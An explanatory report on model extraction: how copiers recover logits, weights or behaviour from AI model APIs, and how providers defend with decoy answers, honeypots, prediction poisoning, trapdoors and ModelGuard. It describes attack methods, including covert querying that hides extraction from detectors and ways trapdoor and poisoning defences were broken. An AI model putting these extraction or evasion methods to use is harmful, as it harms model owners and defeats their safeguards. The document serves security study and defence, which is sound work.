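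Even when the probabilities are hidden, callers can recover logits if they can still adjust them. They raise a token's bonus until that token appears in the output, and the bonus it needed shows how far its logit was below the highest one. Carlini and colleagues recovered logits this way at 3.7 queries each. Chen and Gong (2026), in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, exploited the tiny rounding errors that occur when the software adds the bonus. They recovered the last layer of a small public model from the chosen tokens alone, again except for an unknown mixing table.

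Theoretical work has also progressed on attention, the mechanism a language model uses to relate words to one another. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (2026) studies how to recover attention weights from outputs alone, though in a simplified setting with no immediate practical implications. None of this 2026 work recovers weights from any layer before the last in a full-sized commercial model.

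### How many answers the weights would take

The number of bits in a model's weights sets a minimum on how much output an attacker needs to recover them all. Suppose a model has 100 billion weights of 16 bits each, or 1.6 trillion bits, and a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, which is Carlini and colleagues' figure for GPT-4. Each output token is one of 100,000 options, so it carries at most log₂ 100,000, or about 16.6, bits. The attacker therefore needs at least 96 billion tokens.

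With fewer tokens, there are more possible models than possible sets of replies. Some models must therefore give identical replies, and the attacker cannot tell which of them is behind the API. Better questions don't help, because the attacker will ask two models the same next question if their replies so far have been the same.

The count assumes that the weights cannot be compressed. Carlini and colleagues say companies typically store large production models at 4 or 8 bits per weight, and at 4 bits the minimum falls to 24 billion tokens. But real text carries much less than 16.6 bits per token, because a reader can often guess the next word, so the true minimum is higher.

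A rich attacker could afford even 96 billion tokens. At an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens, they would cost just under $1 million, a small fraction of the cost of training a large model. The more serious obstacle is that nobody knows how to recover a model's weights from its text. The 96 billion minimum also assumes that the API returns only text. If it returned 100,000 16-bit logits with every token, the minimum would fall to a million tokens, which gives providers another reason to hide logits.

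Copying a model's behaviour takes far less information than copying its weights. A million worked solutions of 500 tokens each contain at most 8.3 billion bits, or about half of one per cent of what the 16-bit weights hold. They could still teach a student model a good deal of mathematics, especially if it is already capable, knows the language and lacks only the method. For classifiers, a label chosen from K classes carries at most log₂ K bits, as Biswas and colleagues note, so 250 labels for single digits carry at most 830 bits. Yet 250 queries were enough for Jagielski and colleagues to copy a house-number classifier to within two percentage points of its accuracy. Someone who can see only text therefore has good reason to copy the model's behaviour rather than its weights.

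### What false answers cost a learner

Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions and the provider reverses 20% of its answers at random, making a new random choice each time a question is asked. A copier can ask every question five times and take the majority answer. The majority is wrong only if at least three of the five answers are false, which happens 5.8% of the time. Asking fifteen times lowers the error rate to 0.4%. Both the copier and any customer who wants reliable answers have to pay for the extra queries.

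The provider can stop people from identifying decoys through repeated queries by always giving the same answer to the same question. It can use a secret key to determine which questions get false answers, so it doesn't need to keep a list. However, this also means customers can't correct the errors by asking again.

Fixed decoys do not stop a copier looking for a general rule. Dana Angluin and Philip Laird proved in 1988 that a learner can still find the right rule when a fraction η of the yes-or-no examples are wrong, as long as the errors are random and η is below one half. The number of examples needed rises by a factor of about 1/(1 − 2η)².

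This factor comes from comparing the true rule with a rival on questions where they disagree. Without decoys, every answer matches the true rule. If 20% of the answers are false (η = 0.2), about 80 out of 100 answers match the true rule and 20 match the rival, a lead of 60. In general, the lead after n questions is about n(1 − 2η), but chance can shift it by an amount that grows with the square root of n. For the lead to exceed this random variation, n must grow in proportion to 1/(1 − 2η)².

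| Answers reversed | Error after a majority of five, if decoys are fresh | Examples needed to find the rule, if decoys are fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9% | 1.6 times as many |
| 20% | 5.8% | 2.8 times as many |
| 30% | 16% | 6 times as many |
| 40% | 32% | 25 times as many |
| 45% | 41% | 100 times as many |

If the provider falsifies 20% of its answers, a copier who would have needed 10,000 examples needs about 28,000. To make the copier need a hundred times as many, the provider has to falsify 45%, which leaves its answers barely more accurate than coin tosses. That is a bad trade for the provider, and the copier's model may still end up more accurate than the answers it learned from, because it learns the underlying rule and can't predict which answers will be false.

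The provider could do better by making its errors systematic. If every answer about a certain kind of equation contains the same mistake, the examples all fit the same false rule, and collecting more of them won't help. The copier would need another source of correct answers, such as a textbook or a program that checks the results. But every customer who asks about that kind of equation also gets the mistake.

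Calculating exact weights is much more sensitive to noise. Suppose random noise shifts each numerical answer by about 0.01 and an attacker needs each answer to within 0.00000001. Averaging n repetitions reduces the noise by a factor of √n, so the attacker would have to ask each question about a trillion times. Longer steps reduce the precision needed, as they did against rounding, but only up to the next kink. Small random errors that customers would hardly notice can therefore protect a network's exact weights fairly well, but they offer much less protection against a copier who only wants a similar model.

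### Functions that nobody can learn from queries

A copier who sees everything a customer sees may still be unable to learn the model. Cryptographers use pseudorandom functions, which turn a question and a secret key into an answer. The same question always gets the same answer, but to anyone without the key the answers look like coin tosses. If the function is secure, someone who has seen the answers to a million questions of their own choosing still has practically no better than an even chance of guessing the answer to a new question.

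If the key has 128 bits, somewhat more than 128 yes-or-no answers will almost certainly fit only one key. But finding that key could mean trying 2¹²⁸ keys, which no computer can do. Counting bits can therefore show that an attacker has too few answers, but not that the attacker has enough to succeed in practice.

An engineer could build a neural network that computes a pseudorandom function on strings of zeros and ones, so no efficient method can copy every possible network from its answers to such inputs. The models that companies sell are unlikely to be this hard to copy. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov note that cryptographers took decades to design ciphers that withstand chosen queries, whereas nobody designs neural networks with such attacks in mind. They would be very surprised if networks turned out to be secure by accident.

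There is also a more basic reason: people pay for a model because its answers follow patterns that hold for new questions, and a student can learn those patterns from examples, as the model itself did. Copying may still be expensive, since the developer may have used more data and computing power than a copier can afford, but it is not hopeless in the way that predicting a pseudorandom function is.

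Some parts of a model may be harder to copy. If the model has memorised a million unrelated facts, the copier has to ask about each one. A provider could also train the model to respond in a special way to certain secret inputs, which a copier would probably never come across. Neither would prevent the copier from training a student model to do algebra.

Noise can also make an easy problem hard. Suppose a function takes a string of 1,000 bits and answers yes if the number of ones in a secret set of positions is odd. If the answers are correct, a little over 1,000 random questions give enough linear equations to find the secret set in moments. If the provider reverses 20% of the answers, the answers to about 3,600 random questions still contain enough information to identify the set, but nobody knows an efficient way to find it. Cryptographers call this problem learning parity with noise,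 and some of their systems are secure only if it is hard.

That difficulty disappears when the attacker can choose the questions. The attacker sends a random string, then the same string with one bit changed. The two true answers differ only if the changed position belongs to the secret set. With 20% of the answers false, the comparison is wrong 32% of the time, so the attacker repeats it with new strings and takes a majority vote. About 200 pairs for each position, or 400,000 queries in all, are almost certain to reveal the whole set. Fixed decoys don't help the provider, because the attacker never has to ask the same question twice.

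### Hiding an extraction attempt among ordinary queries

A provider could easily spot someone who sends 400,000 questions in pairs that differ by a single bit. It could then ban the account or, as in *Caliber*, send it decoys.

Canetti and Karchmer (2021), in *Covert Learning*, asked whether a learner can find a function by choosing useful questions without revealing the function, or even what kind of function it is looking for, to an untrusted intermediary. The intermediary sees every question and answer and may alter the answers. Holmgren and Jawale (2023), in *Locally Covert Learning*, described the goal as preventing an observer of the whole exchange from efficiently learning more about the function than random questions and answers would have shown.

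The learner disguises its questions by using a secret of its own to generate them. They look like random strings to the observer, but the learner can use the secret to extract what it needs from the answers. The disguise depends on the hardness of learning parity with noise, which might have protected the model's owner but here protects the copier. An observer who could solve that problem could also see through the disguise.

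*Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses* (Karchmer, 2023) applies this idea to defences that look for extraction in the pattern of a client's queries. Karchmer calls such a defence complete if honest clients can use the model freely, and sound if it catches attackers before they can reconstruct the model. He proved that, if learning parity with noise is extremely hard, no efficient defence of this kind can be both complete and sound for decision trees of moderate size. A decision tree reaches its answer through a series of simple tests, such as whether an applicant's income is above a certain level.

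The theorem rules out a general guarantee, but detection may still work against the copiers companies face, who may not bother with such a disguise. Decision trees are also much simpler than language models, and nobody has shown how to disguise the collection of training data for a student model in the same way. Random strings of bits might pass as normal traffic for some classifiers, but customers of a language model write sentences, so a copier's queries would have to resemble those.

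Karchmer's result also covers only what a provider can infer from the queries. If 200 accounts all pay with the same card, the provider has evidence that they are linked, however unremarkable their questions are.

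## Decoys in computer security and what each relies on

Security engineers were using decoys such as fake servers, passwords and messages against intruders long before anyone proposed decoys for AI models. These can work well because honest users either never encounter them or can recognise them. Decoys are harder to use against a copier with an ordinary account, because whatever keeps customers away from them may keep the copier away too.

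Engineers often call decoys "honey" objects. Juels (2014), in *A Bodyguard of Lies*, considers one real object among fakes and gives two conditions for the fakes to deceive anyone. Indistinguishability means that an attacker finds it hard to tell the fakes from the real object. Secrecy means that the attacker doesn't know which object is real, even if the attacker knows that the defender uses decoys. The defender therefore has to keep that knowledge apart from the objects, either in the mind of the user who picks the right one or on a separate system, called a honeychecker, that raises an alarm when someone picks a wrong one. Juels adds that honest users should be able to spot the fakes effortlessly or rarely come across them.

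An AI provider can often make convincing decoys. A language model can now write realistic fake e-mails in seconds, a task Juels described as intractable, and it can write a false solution in the same style as a true one. The provider can also easily keep the list of false answers secret. Protecting honest users is harder, because the tutoring company would receive every false solution without the list that identifies them.

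### Honeypots

A honeypot is a computer or account that looks useful to an intruder but does no real work. Suppose a company adds fake machines to its network. Employees have no reason to connect to them, so anyone who does is probably an intruder. The company can treat a single connection as a warning, without judging whether the visitor's behaviour looks suspicious.

Intruders are also easy to mislead because, as *Deception for Computer Security Defense* points out, they rely heavily on data from the network, which the defender can manipulate. Someone copying an AI model similarly relies on the provider's answers, but can check some of them against a textbook or another model.

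The best evidence on how honeypots affect skilled intruders comes from an experiment on red-teamers, professionals whom organisations pay to attack their systems and report the weaknesses. Ferguson-Walter, Shade and colleagues recruited more than 130 of them for *The Tularosa study*, which they believed was the largest study of its kind on professionals. Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues (2021), in *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception*, analysed the results for 123 participants.

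Each participant spent a day attacking a separate copy of a simulated network with 25 Windows and 25 Linux machines. For about half of the participants, the experimenters added 50 decoys. These responded to scans almost exactly as real machines did, but every attempt to break into them failed. The experimenters also told some participants in both groups that there might be deception on the network. The weaknesses they left in several machines included one that could be exploited with EternalBlue, a well-known attack on Windows file sharing.

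| Group | Participants | Successful exploits reported, on average | EternalBlue attempts detected, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No decoys, no warning | 35 | 8.4 | 3.87 |
| No decoys, warning | 28 | 4.8 | 3.82 |
| Decoys, no warning | 30 | 2.3 | 2.90 |
| Decoys and warning | 30 | 1.9 | 0.87 |

Overall, participants reported an average of 6.5 successful exploits without decoys and 1.4 with them. The combined figure of 1.4 is hard to reconcile with the separate averages of 2.3 and 1.9, but the drop is large whichever figures are used. In the groups with decoys, 52% of commands containing a machine's address targeted a decoy. Half the machines were decoys, so the professionals did no better than if they had chosen targets at random. Each of them set off a decoy alarm before reporting a successful attack on a real machine.

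Warning participants about the deception did not help them get around it. Those who had both decoys and a warning made the least progress on several measures. They set off their first decoy alarm after about 12 minutes on average, compared with 21 minutes for those with decoys and no warning. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues think this was because they were looking for the deception. Only one participant correctly identified any decoys, and that person also mistook several real machines for decoys and reported that every machine "seemed like it could be a honeypot". The warning had no statistically significant effect on participants whose network had no decoys, although some of them blamed their failures on deception that wasn't there.

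A smaller body of evidence supports the same conclusion. In *The Moonraker Study*, Shade, Rogers and colleagues placed the deception on individual machines and found that it stopped participants from completing a data theft and left them more confused.

The Tularosa participants faced no penalty for being caught and had only a day, whereas more than half said their usual jobs lasted a week or more. A patient criminal might do better against the same decoys. But many commercial decoys are more elaborate than those in the experiment and might be harder to spot.

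These results don't transfer easily to model extraction. The decoys worked by wasting people's time on failed attacks, but a program that collects a million answers can't get frustrated and takes no longer to collect a false answer than a true one. Warnings would also work differently, because announcing the decoys might make customers as well as copiers distrust good answers.

A provider could still build a true honeypot by placing the bait outside its normal service. For example, it might create an undocumented setting that appears to unlock full reasoning traces. Customers would have no need for the setting, so anyone who used it would look suspicious. But a careful copier could ignore it and keep asking ordinary questions.

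### Honeywords

Websites usually store a hash of each password, a scrambled version that is easy to compute but hard to reverse. A thief who steals the file of hashes can guess millions of passwords, hash each guess and look for matches. The thief can then log in as the users whose passwords matched, and those logins will look normal.

*Honeywords* (Juels and Rivest, 2013) proposed storing 20 hashes for each account, one of the real password and 19 of fakes called honeywords. A separate, well-protected server, called the honeychecker, stores only the real password's position in each account's list, such as 7 if it is seventh.

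When someone tries to log in to Maria's account, the website hashes the password they typed and looks for the hash on her list. If it isn't there, the website rejects the login. If it matches the seventh hash, the website sends the honeychecker Maria's name and the number 7, and the honeychecker confirms that this is correct. If it matches the twelfth, someone has typed a honeyword. Maria is unlikely to do this by accident, so the honeychecker raises an alarm. The administrator might then lock the account, trace the connection or let the visitor into a honeypot.

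A thief who cracks all 20 hashes still has to choose one of the passwords. If the fakes are perfectly convincing, the thief has a 5% chance of picking the real one and otherwise triggers the alarm. The chance of getting into two accounts without an alarm is 1 in 400. Juels and Rivest think that even a 25% chance of detection per account could be enough, because thieves usually want many accounts. At that rate, a thief who tried ten accounts would escape notice about 6% of the time.

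The fakes have to resemble passwords that people choose. Juels shows that the thief's best strategy is to pick the password on the list with the highest ratio of how often users choose it to how often the defender generates it as a fake. Suppose one user in 100 chooses "123456" and the defender generates it once in every 50 fakes. Its ratio is 0.5. If one user in a million chooses "marlowe71" and the defender generates it once in every ten million fakes, its ratio is 10. The thief should pick "marlowe71", even though far fewer users choose it.

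The same rule shows why false answers to checkable questions make poor decoys. A copier can check a solution to an equation by substituting it back in. A correct solution never fails this check, so one that fails has a ratio of zero, however natural its wording.

The honeychecker adds little risk. It holds no passwords, so a thief who steals its list of numbers can't log in with them. A thief who steals both the list and the hashes knows which hashes to crack, but is no better off than if the website had never used honeywords.

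Honeywords depend on users knowing their passwords before they log in, but a language model's customers generally ask questions they don't know the answers to. A provider could run a honeychecker that told customers which answers were real, but a copier with an account could use it too.

The alarm also depends on the thief bringing a stolen password back to the website. A copier uses the answers to train a student model on its own computers, so the decoys never return to the provider. The provider may be able to look for them later if the copier releases the student to the public.

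### Chaffing and winnowing

Rivest (1998), in *Chaffing and Winnowing*, described how to hide a message among fakes without encrypting it. Governments were then debating whether police should have access to encryption keys, and Rivest wanted to show that regulating encryption would not prevent secret communication. The name comes from separating wheat from chaff.

The sender and receiver share a secret key. The sender splits the message into numbered packets and attaches a message authentication code to each one, which is a number computed from the packet's contents and the key. Nobody without the key can produce or check this code. The sender then adds fake packets with the same serial numbers but random codes. The receiver recomputes the code for every packet and discards any packet whose code doesn't match.

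In Rivest's example, two versions of the third packet arrive, one giving a meeting time of 6PM and the other 7PM. The receiver finds that only the 7PM packet has a valid code. An eavesdropper sees both times and can't tell which is real. If the codes are 64 bits long, the chance that a fake packet has a valid code by luck is 1 in 2⁶⁴, or about one in 18 billion billion.

The most secure version puts a single bit in each packet and sends both a 0 and a 1 for every serial number. The contents then look the same whatever the message is, so the eavesdropper would have to break the codes to learn anything. This is inefficient, since each packet needs about 100 bits to carry one bit. Rivest also describes transforming a long message so that nobody can read any of it without identifying all the real packets. This allows larger packets and far fewer fakes.

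Adding the fakes doesn't require the key, so an internet company could add them to a customer's traffic without being able to tell from the codes which of the customer's packets were real. Only the sender and the receiver need the key, which plays the same role as the shared keys in secrecy theory.

Under this scheme, the tutoring company would send two solutions to every question, one true and one false, each with a code. The company would use its key to discard the false ones. Someone who stole the stored solutions without the key would have trouble using them, at least where the answers were hard to check. Rivest warns that the contents of packets can reveal which are fake, for example if the real packets contain English sentences and the fakes contain random bits.

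A copier with an account would have a key too. Rivest's method allows one stream to contain more than one genuine message, so the provider could give trusted customers a key that picks out the best answers and everyone else a key that picks out weaker ones. But a provider that knew whom to trust could do this without keys, by sending different answers to different accounts.

### Honey encryption

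People often encrypt files with passwords that are easy to guess. An attacker who steals such a file can try millions of passwords, and can usually recognise the right one because all the others produce gibberish. If the file contains a 16-digit card number stored as ordinary text, the chance that a wrong password produces 16 digits is less than 1 in 2⁷⁴.

*Honey Encryption* (Juels and Ristenpart, 2014) removed this clue by making every wrong password produce a believable message. The method converts the message to a number called a seed, then encrypts the seed. The conversion ensures that a random seed turns back into a message that looks like a typical real one.

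Suppose the messages are four-digit PINs and there are 100,000 possible seeds. If 10% of people choose 1234, the method assigns 10,000 seeds to that PIN. A PIN that one person in 10,000 chooses gets ten seeds. To encrypt a PIN, the software encrypts one of its seeds, chosen at random. Decrypting with a wrong password gives some other seed, which the software converts into some other PIN. An attacker who tries every password gets a long list of PINs in which the popular ones are about as common as in real life, and nothing in the list shows which one is real.

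Honey encryption doesn't require the defender to write or store any decoys. An older system, Kamouflage, hid a user's collection of passwords among many fake collections, so each extra decoy needed more storage. A honey-encrypted message can be as little as twice the usual length, however many wrong passwords the attacker tries.

The method works best if the messages are hard to predict, as card numbers are. The attacker can then do little better than guess that the user chose the most common password. Juels and Ristenpart cite a study of more than 69 million users in which 1.08% had the same password, so this guess would succeed about 1% of the time.

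The protection can fail if the attacker has outside information. For example, if the message is a secret cryptographic key, an attacker who knows the matching public key can test each candidate against it. The scheme can also mislead honest users, who may get a believable false message instead of an error if they mistype their password.

Honey encryption is also weak against an attacker who already knows some of the messages. *Honey Encryption Beyond Message Recovery Security* proves that an attacker with unlimited computing power and a few encryptions of known messages can always recover another message encrypted with the same key. The attacker decrypts the known messages with every possible key, and a wrong key is very unlikely to get them all right. A copier can similarly mix questions with known answers into its queries. This would show how often the provider sends decoys, and perhaps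 on which subjects, but not which of the other answers were false.

Honey encryption separates people who have the password from people who don't. It could help protect stored records of a model's answers if someone stole them. It does nothing against a copier who has an account, because the provider sends readable answers to every account holder.

### Trapdoors in neural networks

Shan, Wenger and colleagues adapted honeypots to image classifiers to catch people trying to fool a model rather than copy it. Attackers can often make a classifier mislabel a picture by changing it too slightly for a person to notice. They typically find such a change by making many small adjustments and keeping those that push the classifier towards the wrong label.

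In *Gotta Catch 'Em All* (Shan, Wenger and colleagues, 2019), the defender deliberately gives the classifier weaknesses that are easier to find than its natural ones. The defender adds a faint pattern, such as a few small squares, to some of the training pictures and labels them all "stop sign", so the trained classifier labels any picture with the pattern a stop sign. An attacker who wants it to classify a speed-limit sign as a stop sign will tend to find a change that has the same effect as the pattern. The defender has recorded how the network's internal values respond to the pattern, and a secret detector flags any picture that produces a similar response.

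Shan and colleagues put a trapdoor for every label into classifiers for digits, traffic signs, everyday objects and faces, then tested six standard attacks on them. The detector caught at least 94% of the attacks while wrongly flagging 5% of ordinary pictures. The trapdoors reduced the classifiers' accuracy on ordinary pictures by at most 1.04%, even though the face classifier had 1,283 trapdoors.

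The researchers also tested an attacker who could only send queries. This attacker trained a copy of a traffic-sign classifier on the classifier's answers, then used the copy to design misleading pictures. The copy had picked up the trapdoor, and the detector caught more than 95% of the pictures when the attacker sent them to the original. A planted weakness can therefore pass into a copy through the answers alone. HoneypotNet, a later defence against copying, uses the same idea. However, Shan and colleagues' detector can only inspect pictures sent to the original model, and a copier who just wants to read traffic signs can use the copy instead.

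Carlini (2020), in *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks*, defeated the basic version of the trapdoor defense in two and a half hours. Detection fell to 0%, even when the detector was set to flag 10% of ordinary pictures. Carlini found that an attacker didn't need to know the secret record of internal values because they could estimate it. The trapdoors are designed to attract attacks, so an attacker can learn from those attacks what the detector checks for.

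Shan and colleagues responded by adding randomness to the detector and more trapdoors to the model. Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, then evaded a version with the added randomness, and the defence's designers confirmed the result. Both attacks assumed that the attacker had the model's files, and the second also assumed access to the detector. An attacker limited to queries would have a harder task. Still, the defence had performed well against standard attacks and failed against attacks designed for it, so testing a decoy on copiers who ignore it is weak evidence that it would work on copiers who expect it.

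| Design | What separates the owner or honest user from the intruder | Does a public query interface offer it? |
|---|---|---|
| Honeypots | Honest users have no reason to touch the decoy | Only for bait outside the normal service, which a copier can ignore |
| Honeywords | The user knows the password, and a separate server knows its place on the list | No. Customers don't know the answers in advance, and copiers don't have to bring decoys back |
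| Chaffing and winnowing | The receiver has a secret key | Only if the provider can keep keys from copiers, who can open accounts like anyone else |
| Honey encryption | The user has the right password | No. Every account holder receives readable answers |
| Trapdoors in neural networks | The owner has a secret detector that inspects whatever reaches the model | Yes, for attacks on the original model, but not for a copy used elsewhere |

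## Experiments with false predictions from classifiers

Much of the early work on decoys against model copying used image classifiers, because success is easy to measure. Researchers train a classifier, let a simulated copier query it through a defence, and then test the copy and the defended original on the same pictures. A good defence keeps the original accurate while making the copy inaccurate. The first of these defences depended on copiers sending unusual pictures or training their copies in a particular way. Later researchers tested these defences against better-informed copiers, and in 2025 a defence called MISLEADER aimed to work without assumptions about the copier's pictures.

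### Copying with unrelated pictures

Many of the experiments use an attack called Knockoff Nets, in which the copier has no pictures of the kind the classifier sorts. The copier sends the classifier tens of thousands of photographs from a public collection and trains a copy on the probabilities it returns. In *Extraction of Complex DNN Models*, Atli, Szyller and colleagues (2019) sent 100,000 general photographs to a classifier of 43 kinds of traffic sign. The collection shared no categories with the classifier, but the copy identified 94.8% of test signs correctly, compared with 98.1% for the original.

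Unrelated pictures are useful to a copier because the probabilities show what the classifier responds to. In an example from *Black-Box Dissector* (2021), a classifier of 200 bird species gave one unrelated photograph a 13.6% chance of being an Anna's hummingbird and an 11.7% chance of being a common yellowthroat, its two highest figures. The copier can learn from these that parts of the picture look a little like each species. But a clear photograph of a hummingbird would normally get a much higher figure, so the low probabilities also give the provider a way to spot the copier.

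### Adaptive Misinformation

An input is out-of-distribution if it is unlike the data a model was trained on. For a classifier of dog breeds, a photograph of a cat is out-of-distribution. *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation* (Kariyappa and Qureshi, 2020) proposed sending false predictions for such inputs and true ones for everything else.

The defence first runs the classifier and finds m, the highest probability in its prediction. If m is above a threshold τ, the defence treats the picture as ordinary. To make this test more reliable, Kariyappa and Qureshi also trained the classifier to spread its probabilities evenly on pictures from an unrelated collection.

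The false predictions come from a second network that has learned to be wrong. If p is the probability it gives to the correct label, its training minimises −log(1 − p), which pushes p towards zero. The caller receives a blend of the two networks' predictions:

y′ = (1 − α) f(x) + α w(x), where α = 1/(1 + e^(ν(m − τ)))

Here f(x) is the true prediction, w(x) is the wrong one, and ν controls how sharply the defence switches between them. Kariyappa and Qureshi set ν to 1,000. If τ is 0.7, a picture with m = 0.71 gives an α of about 0.00005, so the caller gets almost exactly the true prediction. A picture with m = 0.69 gives an α of about 0.99995, so the caller gets almost exactly the wrong one. Raising τ means that more of the copier's pictures get wrong predictions, but so do more of the customers'.

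Kariyappa and Qureshi tested the defence against the Knockoff Nets attack, allowing 50,000 queries, on classifiers of digits, clothing, small everyday pictures and flowers. It reduced the copies' accuracy by up to 40%, while accuracy for honest users fell by less than 0.5%. In the most striking comparison, a copy of the flower classifier reached only 14.3% accuracy, compared with 63.6% under an earlier defence, but the setting used there also lowered the original classifier's accuracy from 98.2% to about 91%.

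The figure for honest users also leaves out those whose pictures are unlike the training pictures, because the test pictures came from the same collections. For example, a customer might photograph a damaged flower in poor light. An undefended classifier would give low probabilities, a sign that the customer should be careful, but this defence would give a false prediction instead. Atli and colleagues point out that deliberately false predictions may be unacceptable in uses such as detecting malicious software.

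The copiers in these tests had no data like the customers', except for 150 starting examples in an attack that generated synthetic pictures. They also made little use of any knowledge of the defence, although some trained on the top label alone. Repeating a query would not have helped them, because the defence involves no randomness.

Kariyappa and Qureshi discuss, but did not test, a better-informed copier that could keep only the confident answers, which are more likely to be true. If 5% of its pictures passed the detector, it would need 200,000 queries to collect 10,000 true answers. They suggest adjusting the probabilities so that true and false answers look equally confident and the copier can't sort them this way.

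### When the copier's pictures look ordinary

Adaptive Misinformation works much like a honeypot. Customers of a dog-breed classifier rarely receive decoys because they have little reason to send it pictures of cats. A copier can also avoid the decoys by sending it photographs of dogs. If the defence lowers accuracy for customers by less than 0.5%, the labels it gives this copier will be almost as good as the undefended classifier's.

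Atli and colleagues had already encountered this problem with a similar defence. They trained a separate network to distinguish the kind of pictures the classifier was built for from general photographs. It checked each picture individually, so a copier could not evade it by spreading queries across many accounts.

| What the classifier sorts | Copier's pictures detected | Ordinary pictures wrongly flagged |
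|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 99% | 1% |
| Eye scans | 99% | 1% |
| Small pictures in 10 categories | 96% | 4% |
| Bird species | 93% | 7% |
| 256 kinds of object | 63% | 44% |

The detector did worst on the classifier of 256 kinds of object because that classifier's pictures resembled the copier's general photographs. When the researchers tried three existing detectors and allowed them to flag at most 5% of ordinary pictures, none caught more than 13% of the copier's pictures.

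In a test that assumed the provider had caught every query, Atli and colleagues shuffled the probabilities in each answer, and the accuracy of the traffic-sign copy fell from 94.8% to 18.8%. However, they argued that any detector of this kind would do no better than chance if the copier's pictures came from the same distribution as the training data. They did not test this, but the detector would have no difference between the two sets of pictures to detect. They thought such a copier was realistic, because search engines and data vendors can supply pictures of almost any subject.

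Such a copier needs only suitable photographs, not the cryptographic disguise that Karchmer's theoretical limit on detection relies on. Atli and colleagues concluded that providers should further investigate marking copies so that owners can recognise them. Later defences such as HoneypotNet took this approach.

### Prediction poisoning

In *Prediction Poisoning*, Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2019) tried to exploit the fact that copiers train on the predictions, while customers only read them. Their defence alters every prediction, so it doesn't need to detect copiers.

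After each example or batch of examples, the program training a student model calculates a gradient, which gives the direction in which a small change to the student's weights would most improve its match with the recorded predictions. The program then moves the weights slightly in that direction. Orekondy and colleagues looked for altered predictions that would make the weights move in a different direction.

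Let G be a table with one row for each category. Row k lists the changes to the student's weights that would most increase the logarithm of its probability for category k. If the classifier returns probabilities y, training on them moves the student's weights in the direction Gᵀy, the sum of the rows weighted by those probabilities. The defender chooses altered probabilities ỹ to make the angle between Gᵀỹ and Gᵀy as large as possible while keeping the total change in the probabilities within a limit, ε.

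The defender doesn't have the student, so it calculates G from a stand-in network. A stand-in with random weights worked best. For each category, the defender then calculates how much an answer of 100% for that category would mislead the student. It picks the category with the greatest effect and moves the true prediction towards it as far as ε allows.

Suppose the true prediction is 60% cat, 30% fox and 10% dog, and "100% dog" would mislead the student most. Moving the prediction a fifth of the way toward "100% dog" gives 48% cat, 24% fox and 28% dog, so a customer who reads only the top label still gets the right answer. Moving it halfway gives 30% cat, 15% fox and 55% dog, and the customer gets "dog".

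In tests with 50,000 queries, the defence reduced the accuracy of a copied digit classifier from 99.1% to 69.8%, while the original lost less than 1%. The accuracy of a copied bird classifier fell from 65.1% to 41.9%, while the original lost 2%. The calculation was slow for classifiers with many categories. With 256 categories, the average response time rose from about 5 milliseconds to 816 milliseconds.

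The alterations usually hinder learning without reversing it. In one experiment, Orekondy and colleagues gave the defender the student's actual weights, which a real defender would not have. At settings that kept the original's accuracy within 10% of normal, the defence deflected the student's training steps by about 25 degrees on average. A step 25 degrees off course still makes about 91% of its progress in the right direction. The defence could reverse the student's direction completely only by making the largest changes possible, which would also ruin the predictions for customers.

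The copiers used pictures from outside the classifier's training data, apart from small starting sets in the synthetic attacks. Orekondy and colleagues also tried several ways around the defence, including repeated queries, cropped and flipped versions of the same picture, and different training methods. The most effective was to ignore the probabilities and train only on the top label. Copiers who did this recovered up to their full original performance against a version of the defence that never changes the top label. The version that sometimes changes it still lowered the copy's accuracy by 9 percentage points in a test on ten categories, but only because it returned some wrong labels, which customers also received.

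Altered probabilities can also retain much of the correct information. Kariyappa and Qureshi increased the alterations until the original classifier's accuracy fell to zero, but copies of the digit and flower classifiers were still close to 50% accurate.

The probabilities matter more to a copier when there are more categories. Orekondy and colleagues found that training on labels alone lowered the copy's accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points with ten categories of small pictures, but by 23.4 points with 200 bird species. When there are many categories, a copier learns less from a label about how they resemble one another.

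Copiers can recover some of that information with extra queries. The method in *Black-Box Dissector* covers the part of a picture that seems to have produced the first label, then queries the classifier again. If it covers the hummingbird-like part of the bird photograph, the classifier may return "common yellowthroat", the second choice that the provider had hidden. With general photographs and at most 30,000 queries, this method improved copying from labels by up to 8.27 percentage points over earlier methods.

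*How to Steer Your Adversary* (Mazeika, Li and Forsyth, 2022) introduced gradient redirection, a poisoning method that disturbed the student's training steps more than Orekondy and colleagues' method had. More misleading probabilities still do little against a copier who ignores them and uses only the labels. In later tests on ten categories, such a copier reached 84.3% accuracy against gradient redirection and 84.7% with no defence.

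### ModelGuard

Copiers who know how the defence works may also be able to undo the alterations by calculating the original probabilities from the altered ones. In *ModelGuard*, Tang, Dai and colleagues (2024) designed a defence for this situation. They assume the attacker knows the method, can run it on their own predictions, and can repeat any query without limit. The attacker doesn't have the original training data but can use data from a similar subject.

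ModelGuard aims to minimise the mutual information between the true predictions and the altered ones. To protect customers, it keeps the top label the same and limits the total change in each prediction to at most ε. This resembles Yamamoto's problem of sending useful data while hiding related data, except that here the true prediction is both the useful data and the secret.

If Y is the set of true predictions for N queries and C categories, and Ŷ is the altered set, Tang and colleagues prove that the attacker's expected squared error in recovering Y is at least

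(NC/2πe) × e^(2h(Y|Ŷ)/NC)

where h(Y|Ŷ) measures the uncertainty about Y that remains after seeing Ŷ. The bound holds for every method of recovery, so a defender who increases this uncertainty doesn't have to guess which method the copier will use.

The main version of ModelGuard does this by returning the same answer for similar predictions. It keeps a list of past predictions for each top label. When a new prediction arrives, it returns the first prediction on that label's list that is within ε of the new one. If there is none, it adds the new prediction to the list and returns it unaltered.

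Suppose ε is 0.4 and the list for "cat" contains one entry of 60% cat, 30% fox and 10% dog. The model gives a new picture 78%, 15% and 7%. The differences add up to 0.36, which is less than ε, so the caller receives the old entry. A picture with 90%, 5% and 5% differs by 0.6, so its prediction becomes the second entry. If someone sends the 78% picture again, the second entry is now closer, but the defence still returns the first. If it switched, the copier would learn that the true prediction lay between the two.

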